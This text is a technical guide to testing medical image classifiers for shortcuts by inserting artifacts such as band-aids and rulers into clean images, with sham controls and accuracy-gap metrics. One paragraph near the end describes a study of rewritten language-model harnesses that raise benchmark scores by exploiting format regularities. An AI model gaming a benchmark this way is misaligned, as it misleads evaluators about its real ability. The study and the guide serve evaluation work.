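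A layer that is good at finding images with an artifact may be bad at locating the artifact within them. In VGG16, the fourth layer was the best of the four at retrieving timestamps and the worst at locating them. The tester therefore has to choose a layer for each step separately. If the tester planted the artifact, the true masks are known, which makes the choice easy but also makes computed masks unnecessary. For band-aids, rulers, pacemakers and insertion tubes, the paper shows example masks without measuring their accuracy. Anyone who relies on such masks should check them against a few dozen drawn by hand.

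The raised brightness in chest radiographs, like reddened skin, has no outline to draw a mask around, but the CAVs still retrieved the affected images almost perfectly.

### Vision transformers

LRP works well on convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50, which build their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and lets each patch influence all the others. Pahde and colleagues considered the available backward-pass methods unreliable for transformers, so they used a method that needs only forward passes.

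They first divide the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They then use SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, to estimate how much each superpixel adds to the CAV score. In effect, SHAP hides superpixels in many combinations and averages how much the score changes when a given superpixel reappears.

Suppose an image has two superpixels. The score is 10 with both visible, 8 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 0 with neither. Adding the first superpixel raises the score by 8 if the second is hidden and by 6 if it is visible, so its value is the average, 7. The value of the second is 3, and the two values add up to the full score. Otsu's method then turns these values into a mask, as before.

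The resulting mask can only follow superpixel borders, so if a superpixel contains both the edge of a band-aid and some skin, the mask must include or exclude both. The paper gives examples of these masks but no overlap scores. Retrieval from the transformer's last layer was good for most artifacts, though its average precision for pacemakers was only 0.47.

### When the mask comes from the network under test

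A more basic problem with these masks is that a heatmap shows which pixels affected the network's activations, and those aren't necessarily the pixels the object covers. If the insertion test is then run on the same network, the test images depend partly on the network being tested.

The microscope circle shows that the first part of the objection is correct. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, has an even clearer example. It trains a network on pictures in which a white square in the corner marks automobiles, then checks where each heatmap peaks. With Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, the peak was in that corner in all the test images with the square and in 92% of those without it. With a simpler gradient-based method, the figures were 96% and 56%. These heatmaps explain the predicted class rather than a CAV score, but they show that a heatmap can peak at an artifact's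 usual location even when the artifact is absent.

How much harm this does depends on the error. There are at least four ways in which it could distort the accuracy gap:

- The mask may cover only the part of the artifact that the network responds to. The tester then pastes a fragment that no real photograph contains. If the fragment works less well than the whole object, the test understates the shortcut.
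- The mask may include some of the lesion. A cut-out with a strip of benign mole attached gives the network a legitimate reason to answer "benign", so the test overstates the shortcut.
- The highest-scoring images may make unusual donors. They contain the band-aids to which the network responds most strongly, so the gap may be larger than it would be for a typical band-aid.
- The masks may suit one network better than another. If the first network responds to a band-aid's colour and the second to its texture, masks from the first may leave out the part that would mislead the second.

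The last problem also applies when a tester compares a network before and after a correction. Masks from the original network mark the regions it responded to, and the corrected network might respond to another part of the same object.

*CAMEO* (2026) uses heatmaps to outline the lesion in skin images, but the heatmaps also picked out a ruler in the upper right corner because of its sharp edges. To keep the ruler out of the mask, and therefore out of every image edited with it, *CAMEO* sets the heatmap to zero in that corner. This only works when the artifact is always in the same place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) calculates separate maps for the shortcut and the task, then removes the part of the shortcut map that the task map also accounts for. When the two overlap strongly, suppressing the shortcut can still suppress regions that matter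 for the task.

The circularity has limits, though, because the heatmap starts from the artifact score, which doesn't depend on the diagnosis. A network can represent band-aids in its activations but make little use of them when it classifies a lesion, and a CAV could still locate them. A good mask therefore doesn't guarantee that the network's answer will change when the cut-out is inserted into a new image, so the test may not find a shortcut. The objection is strongest when someone uses the size of the gap to compare networks, and weaker when the only question is whether a network has a shortcut.

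### Getting masks from elsewhere

The most direct remedy is to draw the masks by hand. An insertion test needs masks only for a varied set of donors, not for every artifact in the collection. At two minutes each, masking 100 band-aids would take a little over three hours. The tester can still use a CAV to find candidates, then pick donors at random from all the confirmed artifact images rather than taking the highest-scoring ones.

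Drawing masks by hand works poorly for hair, which is thin, overlapping and sometimes close to the colour of the skin. A segmentation model, a network trained to label each pixel, is more practical. Wegley and colleagues used ChimeraNet to mark hair and rulers in ISIC 2019, and annotators corrected its output where needed, particularly for rulers that were distorted or partly hidden. *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout* (2025) adapts a general-purpose segmentation model to hair in dermoscopic images. Such models learn from masks of the artifact's location, so their errors have no particular connection to the classifier under test. However, they need training masks for each kind of artifact, and these may not exist for a newly discovered one.

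A third remedy is to take the masks from a different classifier, so that no network is tested with masks made from itself. This is easy to arrange, and *Reveal to Revise* notes that masks can be reused for all the networks in a study. But classifiers trained on the same images can miss the same parts of an artifact, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a mask is right. VGG16 and ResNet50 have quite different designs, yet the masks from both covered only the border of the microscope circle.

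*Probing the Probes* (2025) offers a compromise, the Segmentation-CAV. It learns from equal numbers of images with and without the concept, and from masks that mark where the concept is, rather than from whole-image labels alone. Training shrinks each mask to the size of the layer's grid, multiplies the activations by the CAV, and sums over the channels at each position. It then adjusts the CAV so that the resulting map matches the mask. A person therefore decides what counts as the artifact, and the CAV uses the network's activations to locate it in new images.

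A Segmentation-CAV can't locate an artifact that the layer doesn't represent, and the layer's grid limits how precise the outline can be. The last convolutional layer of ResNet18, for example, has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions. The method would still be a reasonable way to locate several hundred rulers from a few dozen drawn masks, preferably using a network other than the one under test.

A tester who has already used automatic masks can check their effect by drawing masks by hand for a random sample of the donors, inserting both versions of each cut-out into the same clean images at the same positions, and comparing the accuracy gaps. If the gaps are close, the source of the mask made little difference for that artifact and that network. If they are far apart, the result from the hand-drawn masks is the one to report.

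## Inserting the artifact into clean images

Once the tester has a donor image and an artifact mask, making a biased test image takes one line of arithmetic. The clean image that receives the artifact is the recipient. Each pixel of the new image is a weighted average of the donor's pixel and the recipient's pixel at the same position:

x′ = m · d + (1 − m) · r

Here *d* is the donor's pixel, *r* is the recipient's and *m* is the value of the mask. The new image shows the donor where *m* is 1 and the recipient where *m* is 0. A hard mask contains only these two values, while a soft mask also contains values in between, which blend the two images. In a colour image, the same *m* applies to the red, green and blue values. The two images must have the same dimensions, so the tester resizes them first.

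For example, a row of six pixels in the donor image might run from light skin (160) onto a band-aid (220), on a grey scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The skin in the recipient image is darker (100).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 160 | 160 | 160 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Recipient | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
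| Result | 100 | 100 | 100 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Hard mask, one pixel too wide | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 100 | 100 | 160 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Soft mask | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 100 | 115 | 130 | 190 | 220 | 220 |

The first mask copies only the band-aid onto the darker skin. The edge is stronger than in the donor, with a step of 120 instead of 60, but a real band-aid would also stand out more on darker skin. The mask that is one pixel too wide also copies a strip of the donor's lighter skin, which creates another edge. The soft mask spreads the change over several pixels, but it mixes in some of the donor's skin and makes the border of the band-aid slightly transparent.

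A quick test of the code is to use the same image as donor and recipient. The output should then be identical to the input, whatever the mask.

### How published studies do it

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) superimposed a light reflection, a bright spot left by a lamp, on every test image from ISIC 2019. They made heatmaps from a concept activation vector (CAV), discarded by hand those that highlighted the wrong region, and used the rest directly as soft masks.

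Blending with a heatmap as the mask suits a reflection, which is partly transparent and has no sharp outline. It suits a band-aid less well, because a heatmap value measures how strongly a pixel affected the artifact score rather than how much of the pixel the artifact covers. If the plain middle of a band-aid has a heatmap value of only 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 × 220 + 0.7 × 100 = 136, and the recipient's skin shows through. Negative heatmap values are worse because they can make a pixel darker than it is in either image. With *m* = −0.2, the result is 76. A tester who uses heatmaps as masks should set negative values to zero and scale the heatmaps to run from 0 to 1.

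Bareeva and colleagues describe multiplying the donor by its heatmap and adding the result to the recipient pixel by pixel, with no shift or rotation. Taken literally, this leaves each reflection where it was in its donor. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues cut each real artifact from a randomly chosen image that contains it, and they don't mention moving it either. Both papers call the recipients clean, but neither describes checking them for existing artifacts.

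Checking whether recipient images already contain the artifact matters more for some artifacts than for others. Rulers and dark borders are so common in ISIC 2019 that many recipients will already have one. Adding a second ruler probably changes the classifier's output less than adding the first, so skipping the check understates the accuracy gap. This is less of a problem for band-aids because the only images that already have one belong to the target class.

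### Where to put it

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, inserted black frames, rulers and red circles into skin images. They used the same frame for every image, slightly varied the size, angle and position of the rulers, and placed single red circles at random, including on top of lesions.

The positions of the inserted frame and rulers roughly match those in real images. The dermatoscope produces a frame at the border of the picture, so there is no reason to move it, while doctors place rulers by hand, so their position varies. Position matters because a network may have learned to respond to a timestamp only in the corner where timestamps always appear. If the tester pastes a timestamp into the middle of the image and the network's output doesn't change, the tester has learned little about how the network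 responds to timestamps in the corner.

Keeping the donor's coordinates reproduces the position, size and rotation of real artifacts without further decisions. But it ignores where the recipient's lesion is, so a band-aid that lay beside a small mole may land on a large melanoma. If the tester has an outline of each lesion, they can try random positions until the artifact avoids the lesion, or pick a different donor. Discarding the images in which the artifact and lesion overlap, as Nauta and colleagues did, removes large lesions more often than small ones, so the tester must also remove the same images from the clean set.

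Mirroring and rotation are mostly harmless in close-up images of skin, which have no natural top or bottom. In an X-ray, they can produce features that would not appear in a real one, such as a backwards "L" or a pacemaker in the wrong part of the chest.

Size needs particular care when it is part of the shortcut, as with the "L" in the hand X-rays. Random donors supply letters of every size, so some lower the age estimate and others raise it. To test whether large letters make hands look younger, the tester should take all donors from the youngest group. The recipient's own "L" also causes a problem if it stays in the picture, because the network then receives two letters with conflicting sizes.

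### Which donors and which recipients

Using a single donor would test the network's response to only one band-aid. Choosing donors at random is better, but the number of donors still limits the result. A tenth of ISIC 2019 is about 2,500 test images, so with 100 donors, each band-aid appears in about 25 images. Recording which donor was used for each image lets the tester check whether a few unusual band-aids cause most of the errors.

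Donors are easier to find in the training set, because it is usually much larger than the test set. Pahde and colleagues, for example, used 80% of their images for training and 10% for testing. However, the network was trained on these band-aids and may respond to them more strongly than to new ones. Held-out donors show whether the shortcut extends to band-aids in general. They are also safer for judging a correction method that learns from artifact masks, because the method could otherwise learn to ignore the specific band-aids used in the test.

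The tester can also make several versions of each recipient, with different donors or positions. For example, a melanoma might keep its correct label in two of five versions and change to "benign" in the other three. A single version would have shown only a success or a failure, depending on the donor and position chosen. Several versions take more computing time but don't add new patients, so five versions of 500 lesions provide less evidence than 2,500 different lesions. Putting several band-aids in one image is a different experiment, because it tests the effect of more band-aids than real images usually contain.

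In their 2025 framework, Pahde and colleagues insert the artifact into images of all classes, whereas Nauta and colleagues inserted patches only into malignant images. The argument for leaving out benign images is that a band-aid that pushes predictions towards "benign" can't cause an error on a benign mole, so including them dilutes the measured effect. If the band-aid changes the prediction from "malignant" to "benign" for 300 of 1,000 malignant images, accuracy on those 1,000 images falls by 30 points, but it falls by only 15 points if the test set also includes 1,000 unaffected benign images.

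Including the target class provides a control. A network that relies on band-aids as a sign of benign moles should classify benign moles at least as accurately after band-aids are added. If its accuracy on them falls, the insertion has disrupted classification in some other way. It is therefore best to insert the artifact into images from every class and report the results for each class separately.

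Every network in a comparison should be tested on the same images with the artifact inserted. The simplest way to ensure this is to save those images instead of generating them again for each network.

### Artifacts without a location

Brightness affects every pixel, so the tester applies the same transformation to the whole recipient image instead of cutting out an artifact and pasting it in. The simplest transformation adds a constant to each pixel value, capped at the maximum of 255. If the tester adds 40, a pixel of 100 becomes 140, while pixels of 230 and 240 both become 255 and the difference between them disappears. Multiplying by a constant above 1 is subject to the same cap and also increases contrast.

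To test the networks trained with raised brightness as a planted artifact, Pahde and colleagues brightened all the test radiographs. Their vision transformer's accuracy fell from 80% to 25%, and the share of normal hearts it classified as enlarged rose from 12% to 97%. This increase would be expected if the network used brightness as a sign of an enlarged heart. A loss of detail alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result.

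To imitate a real difference between scanners, the tester can match the recipient's average and spread to those of images from the other scanner:

x′ = (r − mean_r) / sd_r × sd_s + mean_s

Here sd is the standard deviation, and the subscript *s* stands for the other scanner. If the recipient has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and the other scanner's images have a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 30, a pixel of 140 becomes (40/40) × 30 + 130 = 160. The tester should calculate the other scanner's mean and standard deviation from images with the same diagnosis as the first scanner's images. An enlarged heart makes more of a radiograph white, so if the tester compared sick patients from one scanner with healthy patients from another, part of the difference in brightness would come from the disease rather than the scanner.

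The original formula can also produce a colour cast, such as the uniform pink that SemanticLens laid over skin images. The donor is a single colour, and the mask has the same value everywhere. This lowers the contrast of the image. With a mask value of 0.3, two pixels that differed by 50 now differ by 35, which could hide a faint structure in the lesion.

In the PTB-XL heart recordings, overwriting part of the signal is the equivalent of pasting an artifact into an image. The planted noise replaces one second of one channel, or only 1/120 of each recording.

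### What can go wrong

An inserted artifact may cover the evidence that the network needs. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that an artifact may overlap clinically informative features, which makes accuracy on the biased and original sets harder to compare. In an example from Bareeva and colleagues, a green box hides much of a bird's beak in a computer-generated picture. Both the box and the loss of the beak then change the network's activations. The box was an object in the rendered scene, so even an insertion with perfect edges and lighting can have this problem.

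Errors caused by covering the lesion should become more common as the artifact hides more of it, and they should be spread across various classes instead of falling mainly in the target class. The tester can check both patterns, and it is also useful to compare images in which the artifact touches the lesion with images in which it doesn't.

The edges of a pasted artifact can become a new cue. Photographs differ in sharpness, lighting and compression, so a cut-out may have a visible outline even when the mask is accurate. The training data contained no such outlines, so the network may respond to them unpredictably. Softening the mask border and choosing donor images with similar skin tone and lighting both help. Planted artifacts largely avoid the problem.

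A bad mask produces only part of an artifact, such as the rim of a band-aid without its middle. People can usually see this, but a network might also fail to recognise an insertion that looks good to a person. Bareeva and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They pasted artifacts into clean images, measured how the network's activations changed, and used cosine similarity to compare this change with a Pattern-CAV made from the dataset's own images with and without the artifact. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

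| Network | Reflection | Band-aid | Skin marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

In EfficientNet-B0, pasting a band-aid changed the activations in a direction unrelated to the one that separates real band-aid images from the rest (the CAV). The network may not recognise the pasted band-aid, or the CAV may be flawed. All the real band-aid images show ordinary moles, while the comparison images come from the whole collection, so the CAV partly represents the difference between moles and other lesions. The low similarity is therefore a reason to inspect the insertions, but it doesn't prove that they failed.

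The agreement is best for all three artifacts in VGG16, the network that supplied the heatmaps. VGG16 also lost the most accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 80% on original test images without an artifact to 20% on images with an added reflection, while ResNet18 fell from 83% to 50% and EfficientNet-B0 from 85% to 58%. VGG16 may rely more on reflections, but we would also expect these results if masks from one network preserve the parts of an artifact that the network responds to.

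An insertion fails most seriously when it changes the correct label. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found that the red circle turned about 1.5% of predictions from benign to malignant, although their datasets contain no such circles. They suggest that the circle may resemble the dots and blobs that dermatologists associate with melanoma. Reflections carry a similar risk, because the reflection CAV also gave high scores to clean images with pale skin or white patches, which Bareeva and colleagues note could matter for the diagnosis.

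If an inserted artifact imitates a sign of disease, even a network trained without the artifact should change its prediction. For a more direct check, a dermatologist can label a mixture of original and altered images without being told which patients appear twice. The test is whether the diagnoses differ more between the original and altered versions than between two readings of the same image.

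### Sham insertions

A sham insertion repeats the edit without the artifact. It uses the same recipient, mask and position, and replaces only the donor's content:

x′ = m · s + (1 − m) · r

where *s* is content with no link to any label. The sham covers the same part of the lesion and has a similar border, so it shows how much these side effects matter. The hard part is choosing *s*, because each option removes some features of the artifact and keeps others.

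| Content of the sham | What it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain skin from other clean images | Covered area, cut edges | Skin tone may accompany a diagnosis |
| One neutral colour in the artifact's shape | Covered area, outline | The outline itself may be the shortcut |
| The artifact's own pixels in random order | Covered area, colours | Colour may be the shortcut |
| An object absent from the training data | The presence of something foreign | It may resemble a sign of disease |

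For an object such as a band-aid, a patch of plain skin is usually the best sham to start with. The patches should come from images of all classes in equal numbers and should not include any part of a lesion. If the artifact contrasts strongly with skin, a skin-coloured patch has weaker edges than the artifact, so a second sham in a neutral colour that contrasts with skin is worth adding.

Shuffling a patch's pixels helps test whether the network relies on the patch's colour or its shape. If the network responds the same way to a coloured patch after shuffling, it probably relies on the colour. Subtracting that response as a side effect would hide the shortcut.

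The red circles come close to a sham of the last type. Mikołajczyk and colleagues included them for comparison and measured how much each insertion changed the network's malignancy score, in percentage points:

| Inserted artifact | Malignant images, average | Benign images, average | Malignant images, largest | Benign images, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 2.21 | 1.23 | 22.01 | 19.91 |
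| Black frame | 30.77 | 32.04 | 62.43 | 63.66 |
| Red circle | 2.27 | 1.50 | 15.51 | 12.78 |

On average, a ruler had about the same effect as a circle that the network had never seen. The averages are therefore not evidence that this network had learned a link between rulers and a diagnosis, although the largest changes were bigger for rulers. The black frame had a much greater effect. It raised the number of benign images that the network classified as malignant from 31 to 228, an increase equal to 22% of the 884 images.

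A frame usually leaves the lesion uncovered, so hidden evidence is unlikely to explain a change in the classifier's output. But a small circle is a poor control for a frame that surrounds the whole picture. A better control would have the frame's exact shape and a skin-like colour. For a pink cast, the matching control is an overlay of equal strength in the average colour of images without reddened skin. This overlay lowers contrast by about as much as the pink cast does.

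Researchers who test language models on documents must also separate a shortcut from the side effects of an edit. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that rewrite a model's harness (the prompts, memory and tools around it) to raise its benchmark score. The rewritten harness can exploit a regularity in the benchmark, such as a table's unit always appearing on the line before the table. The study therefore changes the format while keeping the question and answer. Automated checks reject any change that would alter the task, the correct answer or the scoring, much like checking that a melanoma is still a melanoma after the insertion.

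They also test the original harness on both formats, because a new format can make the tasks harder for every system. On Syn-Ledger, their set of artificial bookkeeping tasks, the highest-scoring harness fell from 94% to 18% when they removed the known shortcuts. The original harness fell from 82% to 15%, so about 67 points of the first drop would have occurred without any rewriting. The original harness serves the same purpose as a comparison network that never trained on the artifact. A sham addresses the same problem by keeping the network and changing the edit.

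### Editing with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can draw the artifact into the recipient instead of pasting it. Such a model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, and it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise. To add a band-aid to a skin image, the tester selects a region, fills it with noise and lets the model remove the noise while steering it towards "band-aid". After each step, the program restores the rest of the picture:

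xₜ ← m · gₜ + (1 − m) · rₜ

Here *g* is the model's current image, *r* is the recipient with a matching amount of noise, and *t* is the step. This is the same formula as for pasting, but the program applies it at every step, so the model can adapt the band-aid to the surrounding skin before the image is finished, by adding a suitable shadow or matching the light. This method also needs no donor and can produce many different band-aids.

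Pahde and colleagues use pacemaker labels for CheXpert from Weng and colleagues, who also developed a diffusion method for removing and generating shortcuts. Removal allows the reverse test, in which the tester takes a real image with a pacemaker, removes the pacemaker and checks whether the network still detects an enlarged heart.

The main danger is that the generator can learn the same spurious correlation as the classifier. If band-aids appear only beside harmless moles in its training images, a request for a band-aid may also make the lesion rounder or more even in colour. The lesion's changed appearance would then contribute to a "benign" prediction, and the test would overstate the shortcut. A mask that excludes the lesion prevents this, provided the program restores everything outside the mask. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, and converting it back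 can slightly alter the texture of the whole picture. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask removes those changes there but can bring back a visible edge.

Some methods use a classifier to steer the generator. If that is the classifier under test, the generator may make whatever edit most easily changes the classifier's output, whether or not the edit looks like a band-aid. A separate network that detects the artifact should steer the generator instead.

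Diffusion edits need their own sham edit, in which the tester runs the same diffusion model with the same mask and number of steps but prompts it for plain skin instead of the artifact. If the sham edit changes many predictions, the classifier is responding to changes the model makes besides adding the artifact.

Pasting is simpler for a band-aid with a clear outline and good donor images, and the tester can trace every changed pixel to a real photograph. Diffusion is more useful for artifacts that interact with their surroundings, such as hair over a lesion or a tube inside the body.

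### Inspecting the finished set

A person should look at a random sample of the images before any network is scored on the set. If a fault affects 3% of the images, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty image. The sample should include every class. For each sampled image, the person should see the recipient, donor, mask, finished image and sham side by side, at the resolution the network receives.

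1. Check that the whole artifact is there and that no part of the donor's lesion came with it. If not, fix the mask or drop the donor.
2. Estimate how much of the recipient's lesion the artifact covers, and record the figure for later analysis.
3. Zoom in on the border and look for seams, halos and transparent areas.
4. Compare the position, size and angle with a page of real images that contain the artifact.
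5. Look for an earlier artifact of the same kind in the recipient.
6. Subtract the recipient from the finished image. For a pasted artifact, the difference outside the mask should be zero.
7. Ask a specialist whether the label still holds, without revealing which images have changed.
8. Confirm that the sham covers the same area and contains neither the artifact nor a possible sign of disease.
9. Count the images per class and per donor, and check that the clean and biased sets contain the same cases.

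If a fault turns up more than once, the tester should correct the procedure and regenerate the whole set. Deleting only the bad images in the sample would leave the fault in the images nobody inspected.

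## Comparing accuracy on the clean and biased sets

The tester saves the network's predictions for both versions of every test image next to the correct label. Most of the calculations in this section depend on which predictions belong to the same image, so saving only the two accuracies isn't enough.

### Accuracy gap, false positives and flips

The accuracy gap can miss some effects of an artifact, so the tester also needs two other measures:

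- The false positive rate for the target class is the share of images from all other classes that the network assigns to the target class. The tester calculates it separately for each set.
- The flip rate is the share of images whose prediction changes when the artifact is added, whether or not the new prediction is correct.

"Positive" here means the target class, which may not be a disease. If researchers plant a black circle in melanoma images, a false positive is a false alarm. When the artifact is a band-aid, the target class is benign moles, so a false positive can be a missed cancer.

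Equal accuracies can hide many flips. Suppose a tester has 500 malignant and 500 benign lesions and adds a band-aid to all of them:

| Lesion | Prediction without band-aid | Prediction with band-aid | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Malignant | Malignant | 310 |
| Malignant | Malignant | Benign | 90 |
| Malignant | Benign | Benign | 100 |
| Benign | Benign | Benign | 400 |
| Benign | Malignant | Benign | 90 |
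| Benign | Malignant | Malignant | 10 |

The network classifies 800 images correctly in both the clean set (310 + 90 + 400) and the biased set (310 + 400 + 90), so the accuracy gap is zero. But 180 predictions changed, all of them to "benign", which is a flip rate of 18%. The false positive rate rose from 20% to 38% because the network calls 190 cancers benign in the biased set, compared with 100 in the clean set.

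If *b* images go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, out of *n*, then

accuracy gap = (b − c) / n

With two classes, the flip rate is (b + c) / n. With more classes it can be higher, because a prediction can also change from one wrong class to another.

Some researchers count only the flips that a shortcut would cause. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take the images that the network did not assign to the target class and define the spurious score as the share that switch to it when the artifact is added. In the example, the network classified 500 lesions as malignant before the band-aids were added, and 180 of them switched, so the score is 0.36.

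A shortcut can show up in a network's probabilities before it changes any prediction. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added patterns to small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Their version of the score counts a test image if the pattern raises the target class's probability by more than one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes. With their strongest noise pattern, this score rose clearly when only one to three of at least 50,000 training images had been altered. Accuracy on images with the pattern didn't begin its main fall until around 10 to 100 training images had been altered.

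AUC is a poor choice for this comparison. If adding a band-aid lowers the cancer score of every image by the same amount, the ranking of the images and the AUC stay the same, even though many melanomas may now fall below the threshold for classifying a lesion as malignant.

### Results for uncorrected networks

Pahde and colleagues report accuracy and false positive rates on both the clean and biased sets for ten networks trained with a planted artifact. The artifacts are a microscope-like circle in ISIC 2019, a timestamp in HyperKvasir, raised brightness in CheXpert and static noise in PTB-XL.

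| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, biased | False positives, clean | False positives, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | VGG16 | 85% | 25% | 4% | 88% |
| ISIC 2019 | ResNet50 | 87% | 28% | 2% | 85% |
| ISIC 2019 | Vision transformer | 81% | 27% | 4% | 85% |
| HyperKvasir | VGG16 | 97% | 68% | 2% | 39% |
| HyperKvasir | ResNet50 | 97% | 60% | 2% | 48% |
| HyperKvasir | Vision transformer | 93% | 42% | 1% | 70% |
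| CheXpert | VGG16 | 83% | 52% | 7% | 58% |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 81% | 42% | 9% | 73% |
| CheXpert | Vision transformer | 80% | 25% | 12% | 97% |
| PTB-XL | XResNet1d50 | 96% | 94% | 0% | 43% |

In the nine image networks, accuracy fell by 29 to 60 points and the false positive rate rose by 37 to 85 points, even though the planting rates were only 10% or 20%.

The heart recordings look like an exception. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, but 43% of the recordings without a thickened left heart chamber received that diagnosis once they contained the noise. These figures would be almost impossible to reconcile if accuracy were the share of recordings with a completely correct result. The false diagnoses alone would push accuracy below 94% unless at least 86% of the test recordings had the condition, which is implausible in a collection covering 23 conditions.

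This is probably because accuracy here is averaged over 23 separate yes-or-no labels. Cardiologists could give one recording several diagnostic statements, according to PhysioNet, the archive that distributes PTB-XL. Pahde and colleagues do not say how they averaged, but the arithmetic fits. If 43% of recordings have a false diagnosis, and each makes only one of a recording's 23 labels wrong, the average falls by 0.43 / 23, or about 1.9 percentage points.

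Under this kind of averaging, a network that gave the target diagnosis to every recording would lose at most 4.3 points of accuracy (1/23), as long as its other labels didn't change. The high starting accuracy also means little, because a network that never diagnosed anything would score 96% (22/23) if the average recording had one condition. When a task has many labels, the tester should calculate the accuracy gap for the target label alone.

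### Allowing for the size of the target class

A network that relies completely on the artifact assigns every image in the biased set to the target class and is right about the images that belong there. Its accuracy is therefore the target class's share of the test set, *p*, which is the floor for accuracy on the biased set.

A dangerous shortcut can produce only a small accuracy gap when most test images belong to one class. On a biased set with the same class mix as Nauta and colleagues' skin images, a network that labelled every lesion benign would score 89%. If it scored 92% on the clean set, the gap would be less than 4 points, even though it had missed every cancer in the biased set.

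Dividing the gap by the largest gap that complete reliance could produce puts different test sets on one scale:

rescaled gap = (clean accuracy − biased accuracy) / (clean accuracy − p)

The result is 0 if accuracy doesn't change and 1 if accuracy falls to the floor. For balanced accuracy, the floor is one divided by the number of classes, or 12.5% for the eight lesion types in ISIC 2019. The result can exceed 1 if the insertion also makes the network misclassify images from the target class.

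If melanomas make up about 18% of the test set, as they do in the full ISIC 2019 dataset, the rescaled gap for ResNet50 is (0.87 − 0.28) / (0.87 − 0.18) = 0.86.

Pahde and colleagues don't give the share of enlarged hearts in their CheXpert subset, but it follows from the vision transformer's results. With two classes,

biased accuracy = p · t + (1 − p)(1 − f)

where *t* is the share of enlarged hearts that the network labels as enlarged and *f* is the false positive rate. The transformer labelled 97% of the normal hearts as enlarged on the biased set, so it presumably did the same for nearly all the enlarged ones. With *t* = 1, the equation becomes 0.25 = p + 0.03(1 − p), which gives a share of about 23%.

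The false positive rate can be rescaled without knowing the class share, by dividing its rise by the largest rise possible:

rescaled rise = (biased rate − clean rate) / (1 − clean rate)

This is also the smallest possible value of Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score for images outside the target class. The true score is higher if some images switched away from the target class, because those switches cancel out switches into it in the totals. The rescaled values in the next table are not in the paper and come from applying these formulas to its rounded figures.

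| Dataset and measure | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, rescaled gap | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ISIC 2019, rescaled rise in false positives | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CheXpert, rescaled gap | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| CheXpert, rescaled rise in false positives | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| HyperKvasir, rescaled rise in false positives | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The two measures agree closely where both are available. Rescaling changes the order of some results. ResNet50 lost 59 points of accuracy on ISIC 2019, more than the 55 the vision transformer lost on CheXpert, but the transformer came closer to following the artifact completely. ResNet50 had similar accuracy gaps on HyperKvasir and CheXpert (37 and 39 points), but its rescaled rises in false positives were further apart (0.47 and 0.70).

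Rescaling corrects for the size of the target class but not for the other differences between these experiments, and it can't show why accuracy fell.

### Separating the shortcut from damage by the edit

Part of any accuracy gap may come from the edit itself, for example because the artifact covers some of the lesion. The tester can estimate this part by measuring how much accuracy the same network loses with a sham insertion, or how much a reference network trained without the artifact loses on the same biased set.

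Here is an invented example that uses both:

| Network | Clean set | Sham insertion | Artifact | Loss with sham | Loss with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the artifact | 86% | 81% | 46% | 5 points | 40 points |
| Trained without it | 85% | 81% | 78% | 4 points | 7 points |

Subtracting the sham loss leaves 35 points for the shortcut, while subtracting the reference network's loss instead leaves 33. The reference network lost 3 points more with the artifact than with the sham, so the sham didn't reproduce everything about the edit. Perhaps the artifact has stronger edges or looks slightly like a sign of disease. Subtracting those 3 points from the 35 gives (40 − 5) − (7 − 4) = 32 points.

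The sham is the easier control because it requires no training and works on a finished product. A reference network requires the training data. The researcher can train it on the unmodified images if the artifact was planted, but must remove the images that contain the artifact if it is real, as Rieger and colleagues did with coloured patches. This changes the training set in other ways. For instance, removing every image with a band-aid would remove only images of ordinary moles.

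Subtracting the sham's errors assumes that the damage and the shortcut affect different images. If they affect some of the same images, the subtraction understates the shortcut's effect. Suppose the sham causes errors on 50 images, and the artifact would have pushed all 50 to the target class even if it had covered nothing. The shortcut alone would have caused those 50 errors, but the subtraction removes them. A more direct method is to use the saved predictions to count the images that the network classifies correctly with the sham but assigns to the wrong target class with the artifact.

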